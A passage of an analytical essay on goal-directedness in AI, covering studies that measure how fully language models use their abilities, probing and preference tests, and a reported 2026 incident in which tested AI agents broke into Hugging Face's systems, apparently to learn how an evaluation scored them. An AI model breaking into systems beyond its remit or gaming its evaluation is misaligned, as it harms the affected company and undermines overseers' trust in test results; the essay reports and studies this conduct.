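The measure also doesn't show whose goal a system is pursuing. Suppose a room is cold half the time, and its thermostat always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. With two possible actions, the thermostat scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A remote-controlled football robot would score as high as one that steered itself in the same way.

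### How hard language models try

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

To estimate the result a model's abilities should give, they tested each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would average several. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres, the model's measuring skill should give 18, and the model builds one of 17. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model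 that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested how fully eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their abilities toward a given goal. In the tests, run in March and April 2025, most models didn't fully use them. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, so the goal-directedness score seems to measure a fairly stable property of each model.

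Everitt and colleagues also told a model either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results on the tower task and discouragement made them worse, but the encouraged model still performed well below its ability.

These models are now old, and newer ones may score higher. The tests also involve only small sets of blocks, and they assume that a small task demands less effort than a large one. Everitt and colleagues raise a more interesting problem, which is that they measured only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those goals instead, much as people cut work short to save energy. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has weak aims in general, and the trained aims might better count as its own than the goal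 in the prompt.

One extra test counted how many times a model chose to measure a single block before giving its answer, as psychologists record how long a person will persist for a diminishing reward. But some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, and the count alone can't distinguish a model that is determined to get the height right from one that is repeating itself out of habit.

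*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a language-model agent's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The researchers changed the agent's surroundings and gave it tasks with several goals. It coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that were only means to other goals. But things that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task influenced it, a little like the patients with utilisation behaviour who drink from any cup they see. The researchers also used probes, simple programs for reading information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned about what to do.

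Probing a network tests the representational view more directly than observing its behaviour does, because that view requires an internal state that stands for the outcome. But finding information about a goal isn't enough, because even a thermostat contains information about its setting, and the network might never use the information a probe finds. A better experiment would change the internal state and check whether the behaviour changes to suit the new goal, as experimenters did when they changed what a pellet was worth to a rat.

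Another approach is to ask a model many times which of two outcomes it prefers, and check whether its answers form a consistent ranking. If it chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case. On a standard model of choice these odds multiply, so it should choose A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. If it usually chooses C over A, no single ranking fits its answers.

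Even perfectly consistent rankings would not settle whether the model has aims of its own. It learned from text written by people with preferences, so its answers may be the ones such people would give. A critic would ask whether the ranking stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded, and above all whether the model acts to obtain the options it ranks highest. If it does, its preferences affect more than its answers, but they may still not be its own, since a company's purchasing software also acts on preferences that belong to the company.

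### An attack "motivated by" a scoring system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the evaluation scored the agents, rather than by stealing the answers.

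On Dennett's view, calling the agents "motivated" is a substantial claim about prediction. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed an earlier account from OpenAI that the agents were after the solutions. That account and METR's lead to different predictions, since an agent that wants only the solutions should lose interest once it has them. If METR's account better predicts what the agents did, "motivated" is literally true in Dennett's sense. A control theorist would ask whether information about the scoring steered what the agents did next.

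On the representational view, METR's sentence also implies that something inside the agents represented knowing how the scoring worked, and that this caused the attack in the right way. Behaviour is evidence for that but doesn't establish it. Dretske and Butlin would also want to know what the agents' training had rewarded. The Decoder reports that METR wants something close to this, namely investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

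Ellis and Jaeger would have to treat "motivated" as a figure of speech, because on their views agents that don't maintain themselves have no aims of their own. The incident is especially awkward for Jaeger, who says that an algorithm acts on behalf of an agent or doesn't act at all. It is hard to say on whose behalf these agents attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI didn't want them to. He could answer that people gave the agents the task of passing the evaluation, and that the attack was a bad side effect. That may be right, but then an aim that comes from people can still lead to something far from what they want.

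The word also doesn't settle what the agents ultimately wanted. Understanding the scoring would help a system that wanted a high score, so it may have been only a means to that end. MacDermott and colleagues' result about the mouse shows how hard it can be to tell a means from an ultimate aim.

Whether the aim belonged to the agents made no difference to Hugging Face. A torpedo that homes in on a ship will sink it whether or not it wants anything. According to *Discovering Agents*, goal-directed behaviour can go wrong in conditions that designers didn't foresee, and systems with very different goals may all seek resources or try to preserve themselves, because both help achieve almost any goal. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI system to use unsafe or unethical means to a longer-term goal. They add that many ethical principles depend on pursuing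 goals only up to a point. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. These risks concern what a system does to reach an outcome, so someone who agrees entirely with Ellis about machines has the same reasons to worry as someone who agrees with Butlin.
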